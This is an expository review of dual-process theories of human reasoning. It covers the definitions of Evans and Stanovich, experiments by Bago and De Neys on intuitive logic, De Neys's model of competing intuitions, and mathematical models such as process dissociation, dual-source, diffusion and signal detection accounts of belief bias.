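The two halves of the Type 2 definition come from different research programmes. Evans had emphasised working memory, and Stanovich had emphasised decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs. They argued that the definitions fit together because decoupling requires working memory, and because people with larger working memories also tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

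The short definition answers the objection about the 64 combinations, because distinguishing two types of process takes only one feature that one type always has and the other always lacks. Evans and Stanovich doubted that any theory in psychology could meet a standard requiring all the features to occur together, and they knew of no specific theory that claimed they must.

They also argued that either type of thinking can work well or badly. Intuition works well in what they called a benign environment, where a person has practised with useful cues and nobody is trying to exploit the resulting habits. It works badly in a hostile one, such as a supermarket laid out to encourage unplanned purchases. Deliberate reasoning can also be biased, as the cigarette argument shows.

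Evans and Stanovich replied to Kruglanski and Gigerenzer that anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so the fact that intuition and deliberation both follow rules cannot settle whether they are the same process. The logic is sound, but it reduces Sloman's distinction between associative and rule-based systems to a rough correlate of a different distinction.

Evans and Stanovich agreed that a conflict between logic and belief shows only that both influence people's answers, not that people use two processes. They based their case on stronger evidence, such as the finding that time pressure and extra memory load make people rely more on belief and less on logic. They argued that if these conditions only made the task harder, people would guess, which would weaken the effect of belief as well.

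When people answer belief-bias problems by logic instead of belief, brain imaging shows activity in right prefrontal regions, which researchers associate with deliberate control. The neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman argued from similar findings that deliberate thought is not just a more intense form of the ordinary process, because different regions become more active, not the same ones. The findings suggest this but don't prove it, since a single process could use extra regions for harder problems, and Evans and Stanovich admitted that there were still few studies.

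Their most telling result comes from a 2010 experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which people of higher ability suppressed their beliefs better than others only when instructed to reason logically and draw necessary conclusions. The ability to reason strictly therefore seems to be separate from the intention to do so. Stanovich had divided Type 2 thinking along this line, into an "algorithmic mind", which does the decoupling and which intelligence tests measure, and a "reflective mind", which determines whether a person uses that ability. Together with Type 1 thinking, these give his theory three parts.

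A single-process theorist can explain most of this. If people have easy rules and hard ones, then time pressure, memory load or low ability will push them back onto the easy rules, and they will make systematic mistakes rather than random guesses. Evans and Stanovich knew of this reply but thought intuitive and reasoned answers differed too much for it to work. They noted, for example, that most people can explain how they reached a correct answer, while nobody reports having chosen cards because the rule mentioned them. This is a poor argument against the single-process view, because Wason and Evans had shown in 1975 how unreliable such reports are, and a person might apply an easy rule without being able to state it.

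### What the shorter definition costs

The retreat made the theory much harder to refute with counterexamples. A fast answer that is right, biased deliberation or the unconscious use of a rule would each have counted against the theory as set out in the tables of 1999, but none has counted against it since 2013. The older theory ruled out many things that turned out to happen.

Kruglanski replied in *Only One?* that Evans and Stanovich had criticised the distinction between two types of processing and then brought it back to defend it. Joshua Mugg, following Sloman, objected in *The dual-process turn* (2016) that the new definitions are too broad. Evans and Stanovich count modules, habits, practised skills, unconscious learning and the regulation of emotion as Type 1. A claim about one of these may be false of the others, so an experiment on habits is weak evidence about Type 1 processes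 in general. The philosopher Peter Carruthers kept two systems, one intuitive and one reflective, but dropped most of the old features. Mugg thinks this defence also fails.

The argument can also become circular. If researchers call an answer Type 2 because memory load disrupts it, they cannot then cite that disruption as evidence for Type 2 processes. They need a separate test. The answers that memory load disrupts should also be the ones that people of higher cognitive ability give more often, and a mismatch would count against the definition. But a match would not show that there are two types of process, because working memory and intelligence are so closely related that a single process that draws on working memory would produce the same match.

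To separate the two views, an experiment would need to test whether the demand on working memory increases gradually from easy answers to hard ones, or whether some answers require no working memory at all. A gradual increase would fit Osman's continuum better than two types. Evans and Stanovich's position is unclear, since they say in one place that Type 1 processes do not require working memory and in another that these processes make "minimal demands" on it.

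The default-interventionist design is easier to prove wrong than the definitions are, because it specifies an order of events. If the intuitive answer comes first and logic enters only through slower deliberation, people who have to judge a syllogism immediately should rely on whether they believe its conclusion and show little sign of having noticed whether the argument is valid.

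## Experiments on the timing of intuition and deliberation, 2005 to the present

Experiments published in 2005 and 2006 supported the default-interventionist prediction that people rely more on belief when they have little time or attention. Later experimenters asked people for both their first and final answers, and found that many first answers were already logically correct.

### Time pressure and memory load

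In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes published an experiment in which one group judged syllogisms at their own pace and another had to answer within 10 seconds. The hurried group showed substantially more belief bias and gave substantially fewer logically correct answers. Evans and Curtis-Holmes concluded that the time limit had held back analytic processes, so heuristic ones determined more of the answers.

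The psychologist Wim De Neys burdened people's working memory instead of limiting their time. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys (2006) gave 308 first-year psychology students eight syllogisms. In four of them logic and belief conflicted, as in "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk", which is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. In the other four they agreed. Before each syllogism, some students saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for just under a second, and they had to reproduce it after answering. One group saw four dots in a complex arrangement, which takes effort to remember. Another saw three dots in a row, which takes very little effort, and a third saw no dots.

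Remembering the dots didn't affect accuracy when logic and belief agreed, but when they conflicted, accuracy fell as the memory load rose. De Neys had also tested the students' working memory and divided them into thirds by score. Compared with no load, the heavy load lowered accuracy on the conflict problems by 13 percentage points in the top third, 16 in the middle and 22 in the bottom. These differences between the thirds were small enough to be due to chance.

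The dots do not seem to have harmed accuracy just by making the premises harder to read, because the students did no worse on the problems without conflict. The results also count against the idea that people with small working memories reason by belief alone. If they did, the dots would have had no logical reasoning to disrupt, but the bottom third suffered at least as much as the others. De Neys acknowledged that the experiment did not address whether a single system could do the work of both systems.

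Later studies suggest that the effect is modest. De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) cites one of the largest, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which similar constraints lowered accuracy from 62% to 52% across a wide range of reasoning problems. People still gave the supposedly deliberate answer about half the time when they had little chance to deliberate.

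Neither the 2005 nor the 2006 experiment shows which answer came to mind first. A student who correctly accepted the whale argument may have first rejected it and then reconsidered, or may have reasoned logically from the start.

### Two answers to one problem

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues introduced a more direct method in 2011. People first give whatever answer comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. Thompson's group found that people rarely changed their answers. But some people may have ignored the instruction to answer at once. When researchers first tried to impose a deadline on long problems, they had to allow 12 seconds, which is long enough to deliberate.

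Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, shortened the problems so that they could set a much stricter limit. They asked 52 people just to read the problems and click on any answer, which took between 2.6 and 2.9 seconds on average, and so gave people who had to solve them 3 seconds. They then ran four experiments online, with 419 people in all:

- In the first, people had only the instruction to answer immediately.
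- In the second, they had 3 seconds for the first answer.
- In the third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving the first answer.
- In the fourth, they had both the time limit and the dots, and had to remember the dots until they had given the final answer as well.

Each person judged eight syllogisms and eight problems about proportions. In a typical proportion problem, Person L is funny and comes from a group of 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and participants had to decide whether L is more likely to be an accountant or a clown. Bago and De Neys counted "accountant" as correct. There are 199 accountants for every clown, so the two would be equally likely only if being funny were 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants.

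Half the problems set logic or probability against belief. On those, people's pairs of answers divided like this:

| First answer | Final answer | Proportion problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10% | 6% |
| Correct | Correct | 30% | 42% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

In the default-interventionist design, reasoning corrects an intuitive answer, so nearly all the pairs should fall in the first two rows. The largest group of pairs did fall there, and some people corrected a wrong first answer. But 75% of the correct final answers on the proportion problems, and 88% on the syllogisms, had been correct from the start.

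The constraints did not make correct first answers rarer. On the syllogisms, the share of answer pairs in which both were correct rose from 35% in the first experiment to 50% in the fourth. Bago and De Neys discarded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots, nearly 17% of the total in the fourth experiment, which could have removed the people who found the problems hardest. But even in the first experiment, which had no deadline or dots, 74% and 84% of the correct final answers had been correct at first.

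Guessing cannot explain the results either. Suppose some people answer by belief and the rest toss a coin. Belief gives the wrong answer on every conflict problem and the right answer on every other problem, so the two accuracy rates should total 100% whatever the mixture. For the first answers, they total about 126% on the proportion problems (33% with conflict and 93% without) and 123% on the syllogisms (46% and 77%). Something besides belief and guessing must have influenced those answers. The influence was modest, since people did slightly worse than chance on the conflict syllogisms.

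People who changed their answers had been less confident in their first answer and spent longer on the second, as expected if changing an answer takes deliberation.

De Neys reports the same pattern for other problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. People whose final answer was 5 cents had often given it as their first answer too. Later experimenters also shortened the deadlines and made the memory tasks harder, which typically did not change the results.

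None of this proves that the first answers involved no deliberation. De Neys concedes that dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds intuition lasts, so a defender can object that the constraints were too mild. But the same objection applies to the experiments of 2005 and 2006, which used milder constraints and had been accepted as evidence by dual-process theorists.

### Traces of logic in other answers

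People who give the believable but incorrect answer also seem to notice that something is wrong. They usually take longer and feel less sure when logic and belief conflict than when the two agree, even under a deadline or memory load, though some experimenters have not found this.

Simon Handley and his colleagues found a stronger sign in 2011 by reversing the usual task. They asked people to judge whether a conclusion was believable and to ignore the logic. People took longer and made more mistakes when the argument's validity conflicted with the conclusion's believability, as when an unbelievable conclusion followed from the premises. Handley's group suggested that the logical answer came to mind automatically, alongside the one based on belief. De Neys and others call such answers logical intuitions.

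### De Neys's model of competing intuitions

De Neys used these findings to address the problem of how the mind knows when to deliberate. If only deliberation can produce the logical answer, the mind cannot detect that this answer conflicts with the intuitive one until it has already deliberated. A third system that compared the two answers would have the same problem, because it would need both first. Constant low-level deliberation would not help either. If it were enough to find the logical answer, no further deliberation would be needed, and if it were not, it could not reveal the conflict. Sloman's two systems avoid the problem by always running in parallel, but De Neys, like Evans and Stanovich, thinks this is wasteful.

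His solution is that a problem can prompt several intuitions, including the logical one, and that people deliberate when no intuition is clearly stronger than the others. The model works as follows:

1. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which rises and falls over time. Its peak depends mostly on practice. Adults who learned fractions at school, for instance, have some intuition about ratios.
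2. The mind continuously registers how close the two intuitions are. De Neys suggests a formula for the resulting uncertainty: U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths.
3. If U rises above a threshold, deliberation begins.
4. Deliberation changes the strengths, by suppressing an intuition, finding a reason for it or working out a new answer. It stops when U falls below the threshold again.

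One of his examples is a choice between two trays of marbles. The small tray has 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. A person who draws a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large one only 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. Here are three people with made-up strengths and a threshold of 0.7:

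| | "Large tray" | "Small tray" | U | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Chooses the large tray at once |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Deliberates |
| Carla | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Chooses the small tray at once |

Carla is right without deliberating, like most of the people in Bago and De Neys's experiments who ended with the correct answer. Anna is wrong, but the competing intuition raises her uncertainty from 0.1 to a higher value, which could explain why people who make this mistake are slower and less confident. If Ben suppresses his intuition about the large tray until its strength is 0.2, U falls to 0.5 and he chooses the small tray. He could instead deliberate and find a reason for choosing the large one, so deliberating does not guarantee the right answer.

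The model explains more of the evidence than the older design, but so far nobody can use it to predict how many people will choose each tray. Unless someone measures the strengths of the intuitions independently, explaining people's answers by strengths inferred from those answers is as circular as saying that a card seemed relevant because people chose it. The formula also gives a U of 1 for two equally strong intuitions, two equally weak ones or none at all, though people's doubts probably differ in the three cases. De Neys offered the formula only as a possible version.

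Thirty-four commentaries appeared with the paper. David Grüning and Joachim Krueger argued that people usually have more than two intuitions. Someone choosing a dessert may be drawn to a cupcake because it is sweet (strength 0.8), and to an apple because it is tasty (0.6) and healthy (0.5). If the strongest single intuition wins, the person takes the cupcake. If the strengths are added, the apple wins by 1.1 to 0.8. The two rules also give different predictions about when the person will deliberate. De Neys agreed that this was an open question that experiments could settle. He also accepted that the model needed a fuller account of differences between people, outside prompts to deliberate and what makes people stop.

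Edward Stupple and Linden Ball warned against inferring from an answer how a person reached it. On one well-known puzzle, people who gave a wrong answer other than the tempting one took longer, on average, than people who gave either the tempting answer or the right one. The slower group had apparently thought hard and still failed. Gustav Tinghög and two colleagues compared dual-process theory to Barbapapa, a cartoon character who can take any shape. They thought the theory almost impossible to refute and meant this partly as praise, since it gives researchers a starting point for more specific models. The same flexibility also makes the theory's survival weak evidence for two types of process.

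### Logic or surface features

The most damaging objection came from Handley, whose experiments had supplied some of the best evidence for logical intuitions. It turns on the difference between these two arguments:

- **Modus ponens, which is valid:** If the shape is a square, it is red. It is a square. Therefore, it is red.
- **Affirming the consequent, which is invalid:** If the shape is a square, it is red. It is red. Therefore, it is a square.

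In the earlier experiments, valid conclusions matched the premises in being positive or negative, and invalid ones did not. An invalid version of the first argument, for example, might end "Therefore, it is not red". People could tell them apart by noticing the word "not", without using logic. *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested invalid arguments whose conclusions did match, such as affirming the consequent. These conclusions interfered with judgements of believability as much as valid ones did.

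*Illusory intuitions*, a commentary on De Neys by Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023), describes two further tests. In one, after training in logic, people became better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when asked to judge validity, but matching interfered with their judgements of believability as much as before. The other, published by Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth (2023) as *Illusory intuitive inferences*, set matching against validity. Matching dominated people's intuitive responses, and logic dominated their deliberate ones. This is close to the old division of labour between heuristic and analytic processes, and the matching cue resembles Evans's matching bias.

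De Neys answers that the intuitive and deliberate responses only have to agree. The mind may reach them in different ways, and intuition might use a rough substitute for logic. Handley and colleagues reply that a surface cue gives the logical answer only when the problem happens to be built that way, so it can just as easily mislead. As a possible compromise, they suggest that such cues may follow real probabilities well enough to be sensible in everyday life.

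De Neys's account of how deliberation begins requires only a rough cue that usually favours the right answer, but such a cue would not show that people have an intuitive grasp of validity. Matching of this kind cannot explain all the evidence, however. Bago and De Neys's sample syllogisms, valid and invalid, contain no "not", so some other feature, such as the order of the terms, would have to explain people's quick success on them. Choosing the group with the larger number gives the right answer in their proportion problems but the wrong answer with the marbles, where nine red ones look better than one.

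### Evans's present position

Evans responded in *Human Reasoning* (Over and Evans, 2024), a short book written with the philosopher David Over. Over and Evans reject what they call the normative fallacy, the idea that Type 1 processes cause errors and Type 2 processes produce correct answers. They admit that Evans and Stanovich inadvertently encouraged it. Both had concentrated on unfamiliar, abstract problems that people can solve only by deliberating.

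On this view, a quick correct answer is compatible with dual-process theory. Over and Evans point out that the experiments on logical intuitions used very simple tasks, and that people may draw an inference like modus ponens automatically as part of understanding the word "if". They take Ghasemi and colleagues' findings to confirm that intuitions can come from an argument's structure as well as from belief, and that some of them are wrong. Experimenters who varied the difficulty of the inference also found that it affected how much logic interfered with judgements of belief. The simplicity of the task is a less convincing explanation of Bago and De Neys's results, because people with unlimited time still got about half of the conflict syllogisms wrong.

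Evans has also changed his account. In his 2006 theory, people might not use analytic (Type 2) thinking at all. Since 2019 he has held that they always use it to examine an intuition to some extent, but often only find reasons to support it, as he and Wason proposed in 1975. Sometimes this leads them to think again and replace the answer. De Neys notes that both Evans and Stanovich have stopped assuming that only deliberation can produce the logical answer.

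Over and Evans acknowledge that some critics will call the theory difficult to falsify because many factors can affect either type of process. The assumption that hard, unfamiliar problems require deliberation could still be refuted. An experimenter would have to show that people can solve such a problem within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, even when no surface feature points to the answer.

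## Mathematical models of two processes, 2000 to the present

De Neys's formula for uncertainty cannot yet predict how many people will choose each tray of marbles, because nobody has measured the strengths that go into it. Other psychologists have written equations whose unknowns they can calculate from people's answers. Some of these models contain two processes and others one, and both kinds often fit the same answers.

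### Process dissociation

The memory researcher Larry Jacoby devised process dissociation in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity. In *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006) used this method to separate rule-based from heuristic reasoning in judgements of probability. By "heuristic" they mean quick judgement by similarity, which is close to Sloman's associative system.

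The method needs two versions of each problem. For example, in one version psychologists have interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and picked one description at random. It describes Dan, who is careful, takes no interest in politics and enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. The description suggests an engineer, but the proportions favour a lawyer. In the other version there are 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, so the description and the proportions both favour an engineer.

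Let R be the probability that a person applies the rule about proportions, and H the probability that the description prompts the answer "engineer". Ferreira and colleagues assume that the two processes run at the same time and independently of each other, and that the rule decides the answer whenever the person applies it. The chance of answering "engineer" is then:

- without conflict: R + (1 − R)H
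- with conflict: (1 − R)H

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives R, and dividing the second by 1 − R gives H. Suppose people answer "engineer" 90% of the time without conflict and 60% of the time with it. Then R = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and H = 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. By these equations, 30% of people reasoned by the rule, although 40% answered "lawyer" in the conflict version. The other 10% neither applied the rule nor followed the description, so the conflict version alone would overestimate how many people use the rule.

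Ferreira and colleagues ran four experiments, each meant to change one process and leave the other alone:

| Experiment | Condition | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (40 students) | Answer by intuition | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| | Answer like a scientist | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Memory load (112 students) | Remember seven digits | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| | Remember one digit | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Practice at going by the description (95 students) | None | 0.32 | 0.70 |
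| | Practice | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Practice at formal reasoning (107 students) | None | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| | Practice | 0.44 | 0.81 |

In the third experiment, the descriptions in the practice problems were informative enough to outweigh the base rates. One problem described a person, drawn from a group of 80 men and 20 women, who had breastfed children and had two X chromosomes. Practice on these problems raised H and left R almost unchanged. The instructions and the memory load changed R and had no reliable effect on H. Formal practice seemed to raise R, but the increase fell just short of significance.

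These results depend on the assumption that the rule has priority. An equally simple model gives priority to the heuristic, which suits tasks such as the Stroop test, where reading the word interferes with naming the ink color. If the heuristic decides whenever it produces an answer, the chance of a correct answer is H + (1 − H)R without conflict and (1 − H)R with it. In the example, people are correct 90% of the time without conflict and 40% of the time with it, so H = 0.50 and R = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The same answers can therefore mean that people rarely use the rule or that they usually do, depending on which process has priority.

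Ferreira and colleagues analysed their data twice, giving priority first to the heuristic and then to the rule. When the heuristic had priority, memory load changed neither estimate, and practice at going by the description raised both. They preferred to give the rule priority, largely because the results then matched what dual-process theorists expected. This is a sensible way to choose between two measurement models, but it makes the results weaker evidence for the theory. A better reason for their choice was that only the version that gave the rule priority fitted Experiment 3, while both versions fitted three other experiments adequately.

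The other main assumption is that R and H are independent. Consistent with this, a person's R and H were almost uncorrelated across the experiments (−0.08). But Ferreira and colleagues excluded people who never chose the heuristic answer when there was a conflict, because the equations cannot give a useful H for them. This removed 2.5% of people in the first experiment and 35% in the last. Pooling everyone's answers, including those of the excluded people, gave the same pattern.

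Ferreira and colleagues also had to drop problems like Linda's. The conjunction rule always favours the single statement over the conjunction, so the only way to remove the conflict between the rule and the description is to change the description. The two descriptions may then influence judgment to different degrees, but the equations require their influence to be equal. The researchers instead used problems such as a choice between one agent with a 60% chance of finishing a job on time and two agents who must each finish half of it, with chances of 70% and 80%. The pair looks better but has only a 56% chance of finishing the whole job on time.

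### The dual-source model

Ferreira and colleagues had to infer the strength of both processes from people's choices. Karl Christoph Klauer, Sieghard Beller and Mandy Hütter published a model in 2010 in which the researcher measures one influence directly. It concerns arguments such as this:

- If you stick a needle into a balloon, it pops.
- Someone sticks a needle into a balloon.
- What is the chance that it pops?

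People can answer the question without the first line, because they know about balloons. Participants therefore rate the conclusion without the rule in one session, and with it in another session at least a week later. According to the model, the rating with the rule, as a proportion from 0 to 1, is:

rating = λ[τ + (1 − τ)ξ] + (1 − λ)ξ

- ξ (xi) is how probable the conclusion seems from background knowledge alone.
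- τ (tau) is how strongly the form of the argument supports the conclusion, whatever the argument is about.
- λ (lambda) is the weight that the person gives to the form.

The formula simplifies to 1 − rating = (1 − ξ)(1 − λτ). If 1 − ξ is called a person's doubt, the rule removes the same fraction of it, λτ, whatever the subject. For a person whose λτ is 0.5 and who thinks it 80% likely that a pricked balloon will pop, the rule halves the doubt from 20% to 10% and raises the rating to 90%. If the same person thinks it 40% likely that someone who drinks a lot of cola will gain weight, the corresponding rule raises the rating to 70%.

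This prediction is the model's main test because it does not depend on estimating λ or τ. Singmann, Klauer and Beller tested it in *Probabilistic Conditional Reasoning* with 132 people from six experiments, who had all judged the same four rules, about balloons, cola, hungry predators and pregnancy. The fraction of doubt that a rule removed did not depend on what the rule was about.

Singmann and colleagues then tested whether the quantities in the formula measure what their definitions suggest. Changing "if" to "if … then and only then" alters the form of an argument, so it should change τ but not λ, and that is what they found. The new wording raised τ by an average of 0.43 for affirming the consequent and its counterpart, denying the antecedent ("not p, therefore not q"). Unexpectedly, it also lowered τ by 0.25 for the two valid forms. In a second experiment, either a nutrition scientist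 or a drugstore clerk said that eating a lot of parsley raises the iron in Anne's blood. The speaker's expertise affected λ but not τ, as if people gave less weight to a rule from a clerk without changing their view of what follows from it.

Singmann and colleagues also used the model to analyze the psychologist Ruth Byrne's well-known 1989 finding that extra information can make people reject an argument as basic as modus ponens. They told some of their 168 participants about disabling conditions, such as that a person gains weight only if they do not exercise to compensate. Others learned of alternative causes, such as eating a lot. Disabling conditions lowered both the weight λ and τ for the valid arguments by 0.28, but lowered ξ, the estimate from knowledge, by only 0.06. Alternative causes lowered τ for the invalid arguments by 0.21 and ξ for them by 0.16. People seem to think of disabling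 conditions for themselves but to overlook alternative causes until someone mentions them.

The rival Bayesian models assume that people reason only from their beliefs about probability, and that learning the rule changes those beliefs. For example, hearing that pricked balloons pop may make exceptions seem rarer. Across seven sets of data from 179 people, the dual-source model accounted for 86% of the variation in ratings, while three Bayesian models with at least as many adjustable parameters accounted for 79 to 80%. The dual-source model's advantage was significant in only two of the seven sets taken separately, but no rival was significantly better in any of them. Singmann and colleagues accept that someone may yet find a Bayesian model that does better.

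Form and knowledge are two kinds of information, and a person could use both without having two types of process. Taking logarithms of the simplified formula turns the product of two doubts into a sum, so a single process that adds up support would give the same ratings, provided that the rule always contributed a fixed amount. Singmann and colleagues deliberately leave open whether either component is quick or needs working memory. They also reanalysed a 2015 study by Henry Markovits and colleagues, in which some people judged whether a conclusion had to be true and others judged how probable it was. The same two sources fitted both groups, with a weight on form of 0.78 in the first group and 0.19 in the second. On this analysis, deduction and judging probabilities differ in degree.

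### Fast and slow errors

None of these equations includes time, although dual-process theory is best known for its claims about speed. Diffusion models do include it, by assuming that a person gathers noisy evidence for one answer or the other until the total reaches a threshold, and then responds. The average rate at which the evidence builds up is called the drift. A strong drift produces quick, consistent answers.

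*A dual-process diffusion model* (Alós-Ferrer, 2018) gives each person two diffusion processes. A utility process works out which option is better, and a heuristic process, which has a stronger drift, favours the intuitively attractive option. On each occasion, the utility process produces the answer with probability Δ and the heuristic process with probability 1 − Δ.

With made-up numbers, suppose that each process answers 100 questions. The heuristic process takes 2 seconds on average and reaches the answer it favours 95 times. The utility process takes 3 seconds and reaches the correct answer 70 times. In the simplest diffusion model, a process takes the same time on average whichever answer it reaches, so any difference between correct and wrong answers comes from the mixture:

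| | Correct answers | Average time | Wrong answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both processes favour the correct answer | 95 + 70 | 2.4 s | 5 + 30 | 2.9 s |
| The heuristic process favours the wrong answer | 5 + 70 | 2.9 s | 95 + 30 | 2.2 s |

When the processes agree, most errors come from the slow process, so errors are slower than correct answers. When they conflict, most errors come from the fast process, so errors are faster. Correct answers should also take longer when there is a conflict. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* adds the time a person needs to detect and resolve the conflict. This lengthens correct answers and errors alike on conflict problems, so errors there are still faster than correct answers.

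Several experiments have produced this pattern. In a 2014 study by Anja Achtziger and Carlos Alós-Ferrer, people drew balls from two urns and won money for the right colour. The better strategy was to update their beliefs about the urns by Bayes' rule, and the tempting one was to stay with an urn that had just won and leave one that had just lost. Errors were slower than correct answers when the two strategies agreed and faster when they conflicted. Later studies found the same pattern in choices between famous and unknown brands and in a game against a computer. These decisions were all fairly quick, averaging 3 seconds or less in the urn study and the computer game.

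Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger (2020), in *Errors, fast and slow*, tested the model on written problems like those Ferreira and colleagues had used, which took people more than 30 seconds on average. Each of 95 people answered 20 problems. When the processes agreed, errors were slower than correct answers, as predicted, and correct answers took longer when the processes conflicted. But errors under conflict were not reliably faster than correct answers (p = 0.081 in a simple comparison). Relative to the length of the text, errors were faster only on problems where the option with more winning tickets had a lower chance of winning, and slightly slower on the other two kinds of problem. The prediction most specific to dual-process theory, that people quickly choose the tempting wrong answer, therefore had the weakest support on the sort of problem that dual-process theorists usually study.

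Fast errors under conflict would not prove that there are two processes, because a single process can produce the same pattern. Suppose one process gathers all the evidence, but the tempting answer starts closer to its threshold. The process will tend to reach the tempting answer sooner than the other answer, which makes errors fast when the tempting answer is wrong and slow when it is right.

Researchers have to fit both accounts to the whole set of response times to tell them apart. *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions* does this for choices between snacks, where people tend to prefer the snacks they remember. Researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether a memory-driven process sometimes replaced a process that weighed up the snacks, or whether a single process was biased towards remembered snacks. The single biased process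 fitted better once response times were included.

Adele Diederich and Jennifer Trueblood published a different model in 2018, which did better than competing single-process models. In their main version, evidence builds up at one rate while a person relies on System 1, then continues from that point at another rate after the switch to System 2. They applied the model to the framing effect, in which people given 100 points tend to take a sure option described as "keep 40" but to gamble when the same option is described as "lose 60". In the model, System 1 responds to the wording, and System 2 responds only to the amounts and probabilities.

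The model can explain why time pressure should make the framing effect stronger. Suppose System 1 adds 0.2 units of evidence per second for the sure option and lasts for 2 seconds. If the person needs 1 unit before answering, the average total is only 0.4 when System 2 takes over, so System 2 largely determines the choice. If a deadline lowers the threshold to 0.3 units, the average total reaches it after 1.5 seconds, before System 2 has begun. The model also predicts that a person's preference can reverse as System 1 lasts longer, if the two systems favour different options.

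Diederich and Trueblood fitted several dual-process and two single-process models to choices and response times from an earlier framing experiment, and one of the dual-process models clearly fitted best. They also pointed out a problem with parallel designs like Sloman's, which is that if both systems raced to answer, the faster one would nearly always win and the slower one would make little difference. Diederich has since modelled parallel processing as rapid switching between the systems.

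### Belief bias and the shape of a curve

Belief bias poses a problem for process dissociation. R, the estimate of reasoning, is the rate at which people accept valid conclusions minus the rate at which they accept invalid ones. The average rates from the 1983 experiments give an R of 0.46 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.18 for believable ones. Either people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, or this subtraction is a poor measure of reasoning.

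Klauer, Jochen Musch and Birgit Naumer argued for the first possibility in 2000, using a processing tree, a diagram that splits at each stage into branches with a probability attached to each. At the first stage, the person either recognises whether the argument is valid or fails to. At the second, a person who has failed guesses "valid" with probability β, which may be higher when the conclusion is believable. This gives two equations:

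- chance of accepting a valid argument = r + (1 − r)β
- chance of accepting an invalid argument = (1 − r′)β

Here r is the chance of recognising that a valid argument is valid, and r′ is the chance of recognising that an invalid one is invalid. Believable and unbelievable conclusions each have their own r, r′ and β. That makes six unknowns, but a standard experiment provides only four acceptance rates. Klauer and colleagues therefore led different groups to expect different proportions of valid arguments, which should change people's guesses without changing their reasoning. Three such groups, for example, provide twelve rates for ten unknowns.

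They concluded that belief affects reasoning as well as guessing, because people search for mental models in a biased way. Evans built this bias into his 2006 theory.

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that the interaction between logic and belief did not need explaining. They used signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators separating signals from noise. In this theory, each argument seems more or less strong to the person judging it, and the person answers "valid" when its strength exceeds a criterion. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. Accuracy is the distance between the average strengths of valid and invalid arguments, and bias is the position of the criterion.

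Suppose that the average strengths are one standard deviation apart, whether or not the conclusion is believable, and that people simply set a lower criterion for believable conclusions:

| | Accept valid arguments | Accept invalid arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable (low criterion) | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
| Unbelievable (high criterion) | 56% | 20% | 36 points |

Validity affects acceptance rates twice as much for unbelievable conclusions as for believable ones, much as it did in 1983, although people judge validity equally accurately for both. When conclusions are believable, people accept close to 100% of valid arguments, so that rate cannot rise much further.

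The two theories make different predictions about how the rate of accepting valid arguments (hits) and the rate of accepting invalid ones (false alarms) change as people become more willing to say "valid". In the processing tree, raising β increases both rates in a fixed proportion, so a plot of hits against false alarms is a straight line. If r and r′ are equal, hits minus false alarms always equals r, and a gap of 36 points means better reasoning than a gap of 17. In signal detection theory, the plot is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The two rows of the table lie on the same curve, so they represent the same accuracy. The conclusion that belief affects reasoning therefore depends on whether the plot is a straight line or a curve.

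Dube, Rotello and Heit ran three experiments in which people judged syllogisms and then rated their confidence. Each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion, so one group supplies several points on a plot of the rate of accepting valid arguments against the rate of accepting invalid ones. In one experiment they also varied the proportion of valid arguments. The points always fell on a curve. They concluded that belief changes people's willingness to accept a conclusion but not their accuracy, and that theorists had spent decades explaining an artefact of how they measured accuracy.

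Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that the straight line applies to plain "valid" or "invalid" answers. Confidence ratings involve a further step, because a person who has recognised that an argument is valid may still report being only fairly sure. If people who know the answer vary their ratings in this way, the plotted points can curve even though the underlying process is all or nothing. Klauer and Kellen added this step to the processing tree and argued that it then accounted for the ratings as well. The added step makes the tree harder to refute, because it introduces more unknowns.

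In 2018 Dries Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people. Believability did not affect accuracy in general, which supports Dube, Rotello and Heit, but it did for some kinds of people. The curves drawn from the ratings were not consistently lopsided, so researchers can apply signal detection theory to plain yes-or-no answers without collecting ratings. Assuming a symmetrical curve, valid and invalid arguments in the 1983 experiments were on average about 1.4 standard deviations apart for unbelievable conclusions and 0.7 for believable ones. This still suggests a difference in accuracy, but the experiments were small, and averaging over different people and problems can distort such estimates.

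If Dube, Rotello and Heit are right, the interaction no longer supports the theories of selective scrutiny and biased search, although it was the main result they were meant to explain. Their account is still compatible with dual-process theory, because an intuition about the conclusion could lower the criterion.

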